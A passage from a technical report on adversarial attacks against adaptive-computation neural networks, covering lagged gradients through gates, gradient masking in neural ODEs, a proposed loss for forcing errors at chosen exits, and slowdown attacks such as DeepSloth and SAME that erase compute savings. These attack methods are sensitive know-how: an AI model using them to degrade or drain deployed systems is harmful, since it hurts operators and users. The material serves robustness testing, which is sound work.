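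AIMER is less likely to fail this way than a plain attack on the expected loss, because its list includes each exit on its own. In the two-dimensional example, it would attack classifier 1 alone and succeed. It can still miss images that fool two exits if finding them requires the attacker to balance the two exits carefully. Exits of one network share layers, unlike the networks in these ensembles, so the 20-point drop may not occur with exits. Running ARC against NEED, with each set of exits in NEED's mixture treated as one classifier, would test this.

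As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of this kind, and no independent replication or detailed critique of AIMER or NEED. NEED's case for random exits therefore depends on one group's measurements, and the gains are small enough that a better-designed attack could erase them.

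## Computing gradients when the path changes during the attack

An attack aimed at the right exits can still fail if its gradients are misleading. PGD computes each gradient through the layers that have just run, but the resulting change to the image may cause different layers to run at the next step. Tao, Duan and colleagues (2022) call this the lagged gradient problem in *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks*. Their method includes the path decision in the gradient, and they published a journal version in 2024.

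### What backpropagation leaves out

Take a network that can skip a layer H. Let F be the features that reach this layer (not the deployed model, as before). A small gating network computes a score q from F, and the gate o is 1 if q is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer runs only when o = 1, so the features passed on are

$$F' = o\,H(F) + (1-o)\,F.$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, treats the gate as a constant. With ō for its current value, the gradient with respect to the image x is

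$$\frac{\partial F'}{\partial x}=\bar o\,\frac{\partial H(F)}{\partial x}+(1-\bar o)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

But o depends on F, which depends on x, so the product rule gives two more terms:

$$\frac{\partial F'}{\partial x}=\bar o\,\frac{\partial H(F)}{\partial x}+(1-\bar o)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}H(F)-\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}F.$$

Together they equal (H(F) − F) ∂o/∂x, which is the difference the layer makes to the features, multiplied by how strongly the gate responds to the image. For a hard gate, ∂o/∂x is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. The ordinary gradient is therefore correct for infinitely small changes, but PGD takes finite steps, which can cross the threshold.

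A made-up example with a single input value, x, shows the effect. Suppose F = x, the layer doubles its input, and q = 1.05 − x, so the layer runs when x is below 1.05. The attacker wants to lower the output, which is the score of the correct class. The original input is 1.10, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.3.

At x = 1.10, the layer is off, the score is 1.10 and the gradient is 1. With a step size of 0.1, PGD lowers x to 1.00. The score there would be 1.00 if the layer stayed off, but the layer now runs and the score is 2.00. Further steps lower x to its limit of 0.80 and the score to 1.60, which is still worse for the attacker than doing nothing. The ordinary gradient is 2 throughout these steps and does not show that going back above 1.05 would almost halve the score.

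Smaller steps help if the tester keeps the best input from the whole search. With steps of 0.01, the attack would pass through x = 1.05, which has the lowest possible score. Smaller steps alone do not solve the problem, because the score jumps at the threshold however slowly the attack approaches it.

### The leaded gradient method

Tao and colleagues replace the hard gate with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1:

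$$\hat o=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda q)},\qquad \frac{\partial \hat o}{\partial x}=\lambda\,\hat o(1-\hat o)\,\frac{\partial q}{\partial x}.$$

The parameter λ sets how steep the curve is at the threshold. The two extra terms are now non-zero, so the attack can account for gates that are close to switching. The researchers call the result the leaded gradient method because the gradient leads the change of path.

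In the example, PGD had reached x = 1.00, where q = 0.05. With λ = 20, the soft gate is 0.73. The ordinary terms contribute 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73, and the extra terms contribute −3.93, so the gradient is −2.20. PGD therefore raises x to 1.10, and the true score falls from 2.00 to 1.10. Other slopes give different results:

| λ | Soft gate | Gradient | Next x | True score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
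| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.73 | −2.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

With λ = 5, the curve is too gentle for its gradient to outweigh the ordinary terms. With λ = 100, it is so steep that it is almost flat just 0.05 away from the threshold. Tao and colleagues ask for a soft gate that stays close to the hard one in most places, changes markedly near the threshold, and has gradients that neither vanish nor explode. A good slope also depends on the step size, because a gate matters only if the next step could switch it.

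The idea adapts backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced for defences with operations that have no useful gradient. BPDA runs the real operation on the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. Tao and colleagues report the opposite for gates and use the soft version on both passes. A tester can try both methods, as long as the final score comes from the model with its real, hard gates.

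### Large gains for one step, small gains for a hundred

Tao and colleagues tested two kinds of image classifier, SkipNet, which skips whole layers, and DynConv, which uses 2D sparse convolution. DynConv predicts a mask for each image and computes features only inside it. Because DynConv outputs zero at skipped positions, its gradient has one extra term instead of two. The baseline was the same attack with the gates held constant. The table shows accuracy (%) under single-step FGSM for these models and for the corresponding static ResNet, which runs every layer. The perturbation limit is in units of 1/255.

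| Network and dataset | Limit | Gates constant | Leaded gradient | Static ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 16.67 | 12.23 | 25.77 |
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 9.69 | 6.71 | 16.03 |
| DynConv, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 30.63 | 18.13 | 21.45 |
| DynConv, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 14.08 | 5.05 | 12.01 |
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 2 | 9.45 | 6.82 | 8.39 |
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 8 | 15.33 | 5.25 | 12.89 |
| DynConv, ImageNet | 2 | 10.20 | 7.84 | 8.39 |
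| DynConv, ImageNet | 8 | 14.37 | 3.36 | 12.89 |

The choice of gradient can reverse a conclusion about robustness. With constant gates, DynConv on CIFAR-10 looks more robust than the static network, but with the leaded gradient it looks less robust at both limits.

It is less clear that the gain comes from anticipating gate changes. Tao and colleagues tried λ from 0.0001 to 40 and found that small values work best with large steps. At λ = 0.0001, the slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.000025, so the extra terms almost vanish and every gate is about half open. The attack then targets a blend of the network with and without each layer. That may well be a good target for a single large step, but it has little to do with predicting which gates will switch. An attack with half-open gates and no gate gradient would show how much of the gain comes from the blend.

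Most of the advantage disappears with 100 steps. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD) broke 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images with either gradient. Tao and colleagues therefore made the task harder by allowing changes to only 5 percent of the pixels. These are the attacks' success rates in percent:

| Attack | SkipNet, gates constant | SkipNet, leaded | DynConv, gates constant | DynConv, leaded |
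|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 52.62 | 53.46 | 46.27 | 46.93 |
| PGD | 51.20 | 52.21 | 44.92 | 45.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.60 | 53.68 | 46.76 | 47.00 |
| AutoAttack | 54.02 | 54.62 | 47.29 | 47.85 |

The leaded gradient did better every time, and also in all eight comparisons where the attacker needed a specific wrong class, but never by more than about one point. Its lead was usually clearest early in the attack. Over 100 small steps, an attack that treats the gates as constant computes a new gradient after each change of path, so it has many chances to recover.

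In the 5 percent experiments on SkipNet, both versions of the attack changed about 3 percent of the 53 skippable layers, or one or two layers per image, so the leaded gradient didn't work by switching more gates.

These results suggest a small correction for a tester who already runs PGD for 100 steps. However, they come from networks that failed completely under an ordinary attack. The correction could be larger or smaller for an adversarially trained network, where gradients are harder to exploit.

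### Much larger gains on point clouds

A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as the output of a depth camera or laser scanner. A 3D sparse convolution network divides space into small cubes called voxels and computes features only for voxels that contain a point. Moving one point across a voxel boundary can therefore start computation in one voxel and stop it in another.

A voxel is occupied if at least one point lies inside it. To make this smooth, Tao and colleagues give each point a value r between 0 and 1 for each nearby voxel. If d_i is the point's distance from the voxel's centre along axis i, measured in voxel widths, then

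$$r=\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+\exp(\lambda(d_i-0.5))},\qquad \hat o=1-\prod_{\text{points}}(1-r).$$

With λ = 20, a point 0.45 voxel widths from the voxel's centre along one axis and centred on the other axes has r ≈ 0.73. A point 0.55 widths from the centre, just outside the voxel, has r ≈ 0.27. If no other points are nearby, the voxel's soft occupancy is 1 − 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.80.

The networks label each point with a class, such as wall or chair. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well the predicted labels match the true ones. For each class, the number of points in both the predicted and the true set is divided by the number in either set, and these ratios are averaged over the classes. The random baseline comes from an earlier version of the work, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network* (Tao, Duan and colleagues, 2021). Without an attack, mIoU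 was 72.22 percent on ScanNet and 65.47 percent on S3DIS, two datasets of indoor scenes.

| Largest move per axis | ScanNet: random | ScanNet: constant | ScanNet: leaded | S3DIS: random | S3DIS: constant | S3DIS: leaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 71.22 | 60.44 | 24.35 | 61.35 | 57.53 | 48.20 |
| 1 cm | 70.07 | 55.51 | 10.87 | 58.50 | 52.35 | 39.65 |
| 2 cm | 57.30 | 38.65 | 5.09 | 52.17 | 45.24 | 30.93 |
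| 5 cm | 15.58 | 8.70 | 2.78 | 23.90 | 21.21 | 7.45 |

On S3DIS, the attack with constant occupancy is only 3 to 7 points stronger than random movement. A tester who relied on this attack would greatly overstate the network's robustness.

The gap on SemanticKITTI, a dataset of street scenes, was less than one point at every limit. Tao and colleagues explain that the features there include each point's coordinates, so the ordinary gradient can reach the coordinates directly, whereas the features in the indoor datasets contain only colours. The large indoor gains therefore partly reflect a gradient that was mostly missing, which is a more severe problem than a gradient that lags by a step. The 2021 version reported larger gaps on SemanticKITTI, from 1.3 to 5.8 points, which also shows how much the comparison depends on its details.

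A badly chosen soft gate can make an attack weaker than using no soft gate. On ScanNet, with a limit of 0.5 cm, mIoU was 68.08 percent when bilinear interpolation replaced the sigmoid, compared with 60.44 percent when occupancy was held constant. The sigmoid's slope, λ, also affects the attack's strength. With a limit of 1 cm, mIoU was 17.07 percent for λ = 5, 10.87 percent for λ = 10 and 20.80 percent for λ = 40. Tao and colleagues searched for the best λ at each limit, which is legitimate for an attacker but gave their method extra tries over the baseline, which has no λ to tune.

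The method also needs more computation. In image networks, every gated layer has to run, so each step takes as many operations as in the static network. On ScanNet, the soft occupancy raised the number of operations from 206 to 344 billion at 0.5 cm and from 273 to 1,076 billion at 5 cm.

### Gradient masking

Lagged gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which a model lacks the gradients an attack needs but is not necessarily robust. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, leaving four with no robust accuracy. Standard adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

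They distinguish three causes, and each has a counterpart in adaptive computation:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because an operation has no derivative. Hard gates and voxel boundaries belong here.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random choices made at test time, as in a model that draws its exit at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a model that repeats a layer many times.

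Tao and colleagues present the lagged gradient as a new discovery, distinct from these causes, because the network's gradient is neither missing nor random. But Athalye and colleagues count a gradient as shattered if following it does not raise the loss overall, even when every operation is differentiable. By that definition, a lagged gradient is a shattered gradient caused by a change of path.

### Neural ODEs with adaptive steps

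Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) show how misleading a masked result can be. They replace a stack of layers with an equation for how the features change over time, and a numerical solver computes the final features. A fixed-step solver takes the same number of steps for every image. Dopri5, an adaptive solver, estimates its error at each step from the difference between a fourth-order and a fifth-order solution. If the error is above the tolerance, it discards the step and tries a smaller one, so the amount of computation depends on the image. For example, an error 32 times the tolerance roughly halves the step size, because the rule multiplies it by (1/32)^(1/5).

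Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, replaced the first layer of a WideResNet with a neural ODE designed for stability. They used no adversarial training, and the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, about 8/255. These are accuracies in percent:

| Solver | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 94.41 | 0 | 0 |
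| RK4, fixed steps | 92.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22 | 71.20 | 63.20 |
| Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32 | 63.87 | 46.20 |

The Dopri5 network would look remarkably robust from the PGD results alone. The researchers then tried two other attacks on a smaller network with the same kind of first layer. Carlini–Wagner (CW) also uses gradients, but with a different loss from PGD's cross-entropy. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates a direction from the outputs at random nearby points.

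| Network | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 with a neural ODE first layer | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES adversarial training | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

The neural ODE is more robust than the adversarially trained network under PGD but has no robustness under CW. Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive solver perturbs the gradients enough to make PGD fail.

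The evidence for masking is strong, but the evidence for this mechanism is weaker. CW computes its gradients through the same solver and still reduces accuracy to zero, so the solver can't have destroyed all the useful information, and the loss must matter too. Each network in the solver comparison was trained with its own solver, so the networks may differ in more than their gradients. Masking also doesn't seem to require a change in the number of steps. In an example with a tolerance of 0.1, the solver used two steps throughout 1,000 PGD iterations, and the boundary between them moved only from 0.262 to 0.244.

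*Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation* (2022) disputes the conclusion and attributes the robustness to the time interval over which the solver integrates the equation. That could explain some differences between neural ODEs, but it is hard to reconcile with zero accuracy under the CW attack.

Deep equilibrium models, which apply one layer repeatedly until the features settle, have a related problem. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) reports that under a ready-made PGD attack, answers from intermediate states looked much more robust than answers from the final state because the gradients were misaligned with the intermediate states. This resembles attacking the last exit of a model that answers from an earlier one.

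### A loss for failure through one chosen exit

Unlike skipping a layer, stopping at a threshold exit does not alter the features. A tester can therefore run every block, compute every exit's probabilities and get ordinary gradients for all of them. The attack still needs a loss that includes the exit rule.

The loss below was constructed for this report and does not come from a published attack. Its penalties have the same form as those in *GradAuto*, by Pan, Zheng and colleagues, which penalises each gate value below its threshold to make a network use more energy.

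Each part of the loss covers one of the conditions for a failure at exit i: earlier exits below their thresholds, exit i above its own, and a wrong answer there. Let p_i(y) be the probability that exit i gives the correct class, and w_i the highest probability it gives any wrong class. With [a]₊ for the larger of a and 0, the attacker minimises

$$J_i(x')=\sum_{j<i}\big[c_j(x')-\tau_j+\kappa\big]_+ +\big[\tau_i+\kappa-w_i(x')\big]_+ +\big[p_i(y)-w_i(x')+\kappa\big]_+$$

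over the permitted images. Here c_j and τ_j are the confidence and threshold at exit j, as before, and κ is a small positive margin. If J_i reaches zero, the deployed model stops at exit i with a wrong answer. For the last exit, which has no threshold, the middle term drops out. The attacker runs one search per exit and needs only one of them to succeed.

The middle term uses w_i rather than the confidence c_i because raising c_i could increase the exit's confidence in the correct class. If τ_i is at least 0.5, the last term is redundant, since a wrong class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class. The term can still help guide the search.

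Suppose a picture of a cat goes to a model with two classes, cat and dog, and thresholds of 0.80 at exit 1 and 0.60 at exit 2. Exit 1 gives "cat" 0.85, so the model stops there with the right answer. Exit 2 would give "cat" 0.55 and "dog" 0.45. With κ = 0.01, the loss for a failure at exit 2 is

$$J_2=0.06+0.16+0.11=0.33.$$

The attacker can change two pixel values, A and B. Raising each by 1 has these effects, assumed constant over the step:

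| Pixel | "Cat" at exit 1 | "Dog" at exit 2 | Change in J₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.03 | −0.005 | −0.03 + 3 × 0.005 = −0.015 |
| B | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.01 − 3 × 0.10 = −0.31 |

The factor is 3 because "dog" appears once in the middle term and, with two classes, counts twice in the last one. Both changes are negative, so a step of size 2 raises both pixels. "Cat" at exit 1 falls to 0.85 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.77, below that exit's threshold, and "dog" at exit 2 rises to 0.45 − 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.64, above that exit's threshold. The loss is now zero and the model outputs "dog".

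Ordinary PGD on exit 2 would lower pixel A, because that slightly favours "dog" there. "Dog" would reach 0.66 at exit 2, but "cat" would rise to 0.89 at exit 1. The model would stop at exit 1 with the right answer, so the attack would fail.

This loss is untested, and several things could go wrong:

- **Conflicting conditions.** A condition that is already met adds nothing to the gradient, so the next step can undo it. Pan and colleagues saw this with gates, and they remove the part of the gradient that would close gates already open. The same correction could protect exits already below their thresholds.
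- **Saturated confidence.** When confidence is 0.9999, its gradient is about 2,500 times smaller than at 0.5 for the same change in log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)). A very confident early exit then has almost no weight in the sum. Writing the threshold conditions in log-odds avoids this.
- **High thresholds.** *Weaponizing the Exit* uses a default of 0.9 because lower thresholds reduce accuracy. An early exit then has to be very confident in the wrong class, so the attack may need several restarts.

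Other exit rules need different terms. For an entropy rule, the attacker keeps entropy above the threshold at earlier exits and pushes it below at exit i. The attack still needs the condition for a wrong answer, because low entropy could mean certainty about the correct class. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes a patience rule, used by some language models, that stops computation after a set number of consecutive exits agree. The attacker then has to make that many exits in a row predict the same wrong class.

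Another approach would be to apply Tao's idea to the whole model, with a sigmoid for each exit decision and a weighted average of all the exits as the answer. This needs only one search, but averaging can lead that search to a compromise that fools no exit, as in the attacks on randomised ensembles. Running a separate search for each exit avoids this but takes more computation. The exits chosen by the game-theoretic method could be searched first.

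### Signs that the gradients are misleading

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. The examples from adaptive models show how to read them.

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** L2W-DEN had lower accuracy under FGSM than under AutoAttack, although the mismatch between exits could also explain that.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** SPSA left the neural ODE with 11.68 percent accuracy, compared with 62.35 percent under PGD-20. A white-box attacker has strictly more information, so this order is a clear sign of a failed search.
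- **An attack with no perturbation limit doesn't reach 100 percent success.** Every classifier should fail if the attacker can replace the whole image.
- **Random sampling finds failures that gradients miss.** The suggested check is 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
- **A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.** With constant gates, SkipNet's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 9.45 to 15.33 percent as the limit grew from 2 to 8. The static ResNet showed a similar rise, from 8.39 to 12.89 percent, so the gates were not the main cause. One large FGSM step is a poor search on either network.

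The test without a limit is more informative if the tester runs it separately for each exit. If the model correctly classifies any image of another class at exit 2, then replacing the cat picture with that image counts as a wrong answer at exit 2. A solution therefore exists, so if an unlimited attack with J₂ finds none, the failure is due to the search.

A tester can also record the path at every step of the attack. If the loss jumps whenever a gate or exit switches, even with small steps, the gradients probably lag behind the path changes. If robust accuracy changes sharply with the slope of the soft gates, the search has probably not converged.

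The absence of these signs doesn't prove that the gradients are sound, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. PGD on the neural ODE became somewhat stronger with more steps, as it should, but still left accuracy at 55.43 percent, while CW broke the same network completely.

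## Attacks that make the model compute more

The attacks described so far aim for a wrong answer. A slowdown attack instead makes the model compute more. In a multi-exit network, it keeps the confidence at every early exit below that exit's threshold, so the image runs to the last exit and the computational saving is lost. If the last exit gives the right class, accuracy stays the same, so an accuracy score cannot reveal the attack.

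In the notation above, an attacker can make the model do its full computation on an image x whenever B(x) contains an image in R_L, the set of images classified at the last exit. Causing an error at the last exit also requires the predicted class to be wrong.

### Early-exit efficacy

To compare slowdowns across networks, Hong and colleagues plot the share of inputs that have stopped early against the computation spent. If S(c) is the share that has left through an early exit by the time the model has spent a fraction c of its full cost, the early-exit efficacy is the area under the curve:

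$$\text{efficacy}=\int_0^1 S(c)\,dc.$$

The area is estimated with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Efficacy is close to 1 when most inputs stop very early, and 0 when the network never uses its early exits.

Suppose a three-exit network classifies 100 pictures, first unaltered and then after a slowdown attack (the numbers are made up):

| Exit | Share of full cost | Unaltered pictures stopping there | Attacked pictures stopping there |
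|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 30 | 10 |
| Last | 100% | 20 | 85 |

For the unaltered pictures, the curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0.8). The three strips under it have areas 0.2 × 0.25, 0.4 × 0.65 and 0.4 × 0.80, so the efficacy is 0.05 + 0.26 + 0.32 = 0.63. For the attacked pictures, the same calculation gives 0.005 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.105. The attack removes five-sixths of the efficacy, but accuracy is 100 percent after the attack if the last exit classifies every picture correctly.

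Efficacy is close to the share of computation saved. In the example, the average computation rises from 48 to 92 percent of the full network's, so the saving falls from 52 to 8 percent. If the curve rose in steps at each exit, the area under it would equal the saving exactly. The straight lines between the points add a little area, and they add less when a network has many exits.

### How DeepSloth works

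DeepSloth, the attack that Hong and colleagues designed, is PGD with a different target. It pushes the output of every early exit towards the uniform distribution u, which gives all classes the same probability:

$$v^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(v^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_v\sum_{i<L}\ell\big(f_i(x+v^t),u\big)\Big)\Big).$$

Here v is the perturbation and ℓ is the cross-entropy between an exit's output and u. (The paper has a plus sign before α, which would push the outputs away from u.) Lowering this loss flattens the output. With ten classes, the loss is 2.30 for a uniform output and 4.15 for an output that gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. A uniform output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so the attack works against both common exit rules.

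Hong and colleagues ran 30 steps with a limit of 0.03 on four networks. They added exits to VGG-16, MobileNet and ResNet-56, which stop on confidence, and used an MSDNet that stops on entropy. The thresholds allowed a 5 percent relative drop in accuracy on clean images. Each cell gives efficacy and then accuracy:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, DeepSloth | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, DeepSloth |
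|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 0.89 / 85% | 0.06 / 17% | 0.64 / 55% | 0.06 / 7% |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 / 88% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.39 / 57% | 0.00 / 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 / 87% | 0.01 / 12% | 0.42 / 57% | 0.02 / 6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 / 87% | 0.00 / 19% | 0.25 / 51% | 0.00 / 7% |

Efficacy falls by 90 to 100 percent. The loss does not reward wrong answers, but accuracy also collapses, so an accuracy test would have detected this version of the attack.

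In another version of the attack, Hong and colleagues replaced the uniform target with one that slightly favours the correct class, and ran 75 smaller steps. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, this left 81 percent accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02. The network looks fairly robust to these images by accuracy alone, but it has lost almost all of its computational savings. A target that slightly favours a wrong class gave 4 percent accuracy and an efficacy of 0.01.

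The standard attack's effect depends on how the perturbation is limited. It reduced the VGG-16's efficacy to 0.22 with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and to 0.12 with a limit on the total change. Hong and colleagues suspect that attacks under these limits are harder to optimise, so a weaker search may partly explain the higher figures.

### Attacks on accuracy often make the model faster

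Before building DeepSloth, Hong and colleagues checked whether existing attacks already slowed the models down. These are efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10, where "universal" means one perturbation for all images, made to cause misclassification:

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 / 89% | 0.52 / 87% | 0.83 / 87% |
| PGD-20, average | 0.85 / 10% | 0.82 / 1% | 0.93 / 3% |
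| PGD-20, max-average | 0.81 / 27% | 0.70 / 6% | 0.89 / 12% |
| Universal | 0.71 / 68% | 0.55 / 44% | 0.77 / 60% |

Both multi-exit versions of PGD made all three networks stop sooner. They raise the loss at the early exits, which makes those exits confident in a wrong class, and the exit rule stops computation when confidence is high, whether or not the class is right. A tester who measured computation under only these attacks would conclude that the networks become more efficient under attack, even though DeepSloth reduces their efficacy to almost zero.

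The control experiment also matters for tests of accuracy. If average PGD moves most images to earlier exits, those exits give most of the wrong answers, and the share of clean images that leaves at each exit is a poor guide to which exits matter under attack. Some other attacks move images to later exits. The universal perturbation slowed VGG-16 and MobileNet slightly, and in Haque and Yang's experiments, many FGSM images left the same two architectures later than the originals had.

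### Splitting a model between a device and the cloud

Some systems run the first part of a multi-exit network on a small device and send an image to a server only if the first exit's confidence is too low. Hong and colleagues split their MSDNets this way and estimated that a round trip to a nearby Amazon server takes about 11 milliseconds, longer than the computation itself.

| Dataset | Clean images sent to the cloud | Average latency | Attacked images sent | Average latency |
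|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.5 ms | 96% | about 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 7.4 ms | 99.97% | about 11 ms |

The abstract describes this as a latency increase of 1.5 to 5 times, and later work repeats the figure. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that this figure compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. The added 3.6 and 10.5 milliseconds are about 1.8 and 5 times that. Compared with normal latency, the increase is about 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet and roughly 20 times on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is so large mainly because the device had handled nearly all the clean images by itself.

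### Reusable perturbations and unknown models

Crafting a separate perturbation for each image takes many passes through the network, so the attacker does more computation than the victim wastes. Hong and colleagues therefore also made perturbations that an attacker can reuse. One perturbation for all CIFAR-10 images, computed in about two seconds from 250 training images, lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.62 but that of the MSDNet only from 0.89 to 0.85. Using a separate perturbation for each class lowered efficacy to 0.47 for VGG-16 and 0.82 for the MSDNet. Random noise within the same limit reduced efficacy by at most about 3 percent, so the universal attack has more effect than noise, though it is much weaker than the per-image attack.

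An attacker who can't see the model can craft images on a substitute. Images made on an MSDNet lowered the VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images made on the VGG-16 had little effect on the MSDNet (0.89 to 0.87). Images made on a substitute trained for a different task, CIFAR-100, also lowered the CIFAR-10 VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, while its accuracy fell only from 88 to 83 percent. The slowdown even carried over to SkipNet, which has no early exits. The share of computation SkipNet saved fell from about 50 to about 32 percent, and its accuracy fell from about 94 to 37 percent.

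These transfer results matter more in practice than the near-zero efficacies, because an outside attacker rarely has the weights. They suggest that such an attacker would moderately reduce the compute savings, at least for small image classifiers.

### Adversarial training helps accuracy more than cost

Hong and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on PGD images, then added exits and trained those on different kinds of attacked images. Each cell again gives efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10:

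| Attack used to train the exits | Clean | PGD-20, average | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.77 / 89% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.01 / 13% |
| PGD-10 | 0.61 / 72% | 0.64 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |
| PGD-10, average | 0.53 / 72% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.32 / 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.82 / 14% | 0.44 / 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD-10 | 0.61 / 73% | 0.63 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |

On the network whose exits were trained with PGD-10, DeepSloth lowers accuracy by only 2 points but removes nearly half of the efficacy. Adversarial training kept the accuracy loss small even though the attack wasn't modified to preserve accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would barely reveal the slowdown.

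Training also lowers efficacy on ordinary images, from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 if PGD images are included. Exits trained on DeepSloth images alone keep more of their efficacy on ordinary images, but their accuracy falls to 14 percent under average PGD. The word "limited" in the paper's assessment of adversarial training seems fair, although an efficacy of 0.33 is much better than 0.01. These results are also for one attack with fixed settings, and a stronger search could lower them further.

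### Slowing down language classifiers

*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar attack, SAME, on language models that classify text and have an exit after each layer. If the model uses the entropy rule to decide when to exit, SAME pushes the exits towards uniform outputs, as DeepSloth does. If it uses the patience rule, which stops the model after enough consecutive exits agree, SAME tries to make neighbouring exits disagree.

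The second loss sets each exit's target to the class that exit ranks first, or to the class it ranks second if the first was the previous exit's target. If every exit in a sentiment classifier predicts "positive", the targets alternate between "positive" and "negative". The patience counter resets to zero whenever an exit's prediction differs from the previous exit's.

SAME also gives more weight to exits at or beyond the point where the model currently stops. The attacker may change up to 10 percent of the words. In each round, the search generates 100 altered versions of a word by misspelling or replacing it, then keeps the five texts that go through the most layers of the network.

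SAME removed an average of 80 percent of the computational saving across eight language tasks. On one of these, classifying film reviews, word replacements cut the speed of a BERT model with entropy exits from 2.40 to 1.10 times that of the full model. A version of RoBERTa slowed less on the same task, from 2.31 to 1.63 times.

Chen and colleagues also found that attacks designed to cause errors can either speed up a text model or slow it down considerably. HotFlip, which replaces characters or words, raised the RoBERTa model's speed-up from 2.09 to 6.48 on a task about duplicate questions, similar to the PGD result for images. But TextBugger lowered the BERT model's speed-up from 1.40 to 1.18 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, reducing the computation saved from about 29 to 15 percent.

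### Turning skipped layers back on

For networks that skip layers, the attacker has to push closed gates above their thresholds. ILFO (2020), the earliest of these attacks, uses the network's intermediate outputs to estimate an input's energy use. GradAuto, by Pan and colleagues, weights each gate by the amount of computation it controls. It also protects gates that are already open and keeps the size of the gradients steady when gates switch.

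The usual measure is the share of the original saving in computation that the attack removes. The table shows this share for three networks on ImageNet, with the resulting increase in total computation under GradAuto. SkipNet+HRL is a version of SkipNet trained with reinforcement learning to skip more, and ManiDP leaves out channels within a layer instead of whole layers.

| Network | Original saving | Removed by ILFO | Removed by GradAuto | Extra computation under GradAuto |
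|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15.08% | 81.36% | 100% | 18% |
| SkipNet+HRL | 29.94% | 46.9% | 88.9% | 38% |
| ManiDP | 49% | 85.6% | 100% | 96% |

The usual measure can mislead, as the last column shows. Removing the whole saving nearly doubles ManiDP's computation but adds less than a fifth to SkipNet's, because SkipNet saved so little. Most of GradAuto's lead on SkipNet+HRL comes from steadying the size of the gradients. That change alone raised the figure from 46.9 to 86.9 percent. Both attacks try to keep the perturbation small but set no fixed limit on it, so their results are not directly comparable with DeepSloth's.

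DDAS applies the same idea to small connected devices. According to Gu and colleagues, it forces a dynamic network onto its longest path to drain the battery and use up memory and time. They give no figure for the attack, so it is better evidence that these devices are a plausible target than of how much damage it would do.

### Three classes of efficiency attack

Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of the field presented at the USENIX Security conference, sort efficiency attacks by what varies with the input:

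- Computation per inference varies in networks with early exits, skipped layers or adaptive solver steps. DeepSloth, SAME, ILFO, GradAuto and DDAS all belong here.
- The number of iterations varies in models that generate text piece by piece. An attacker can delay the end of an image caption, or provoke a very long chain of reasoning in a language model.
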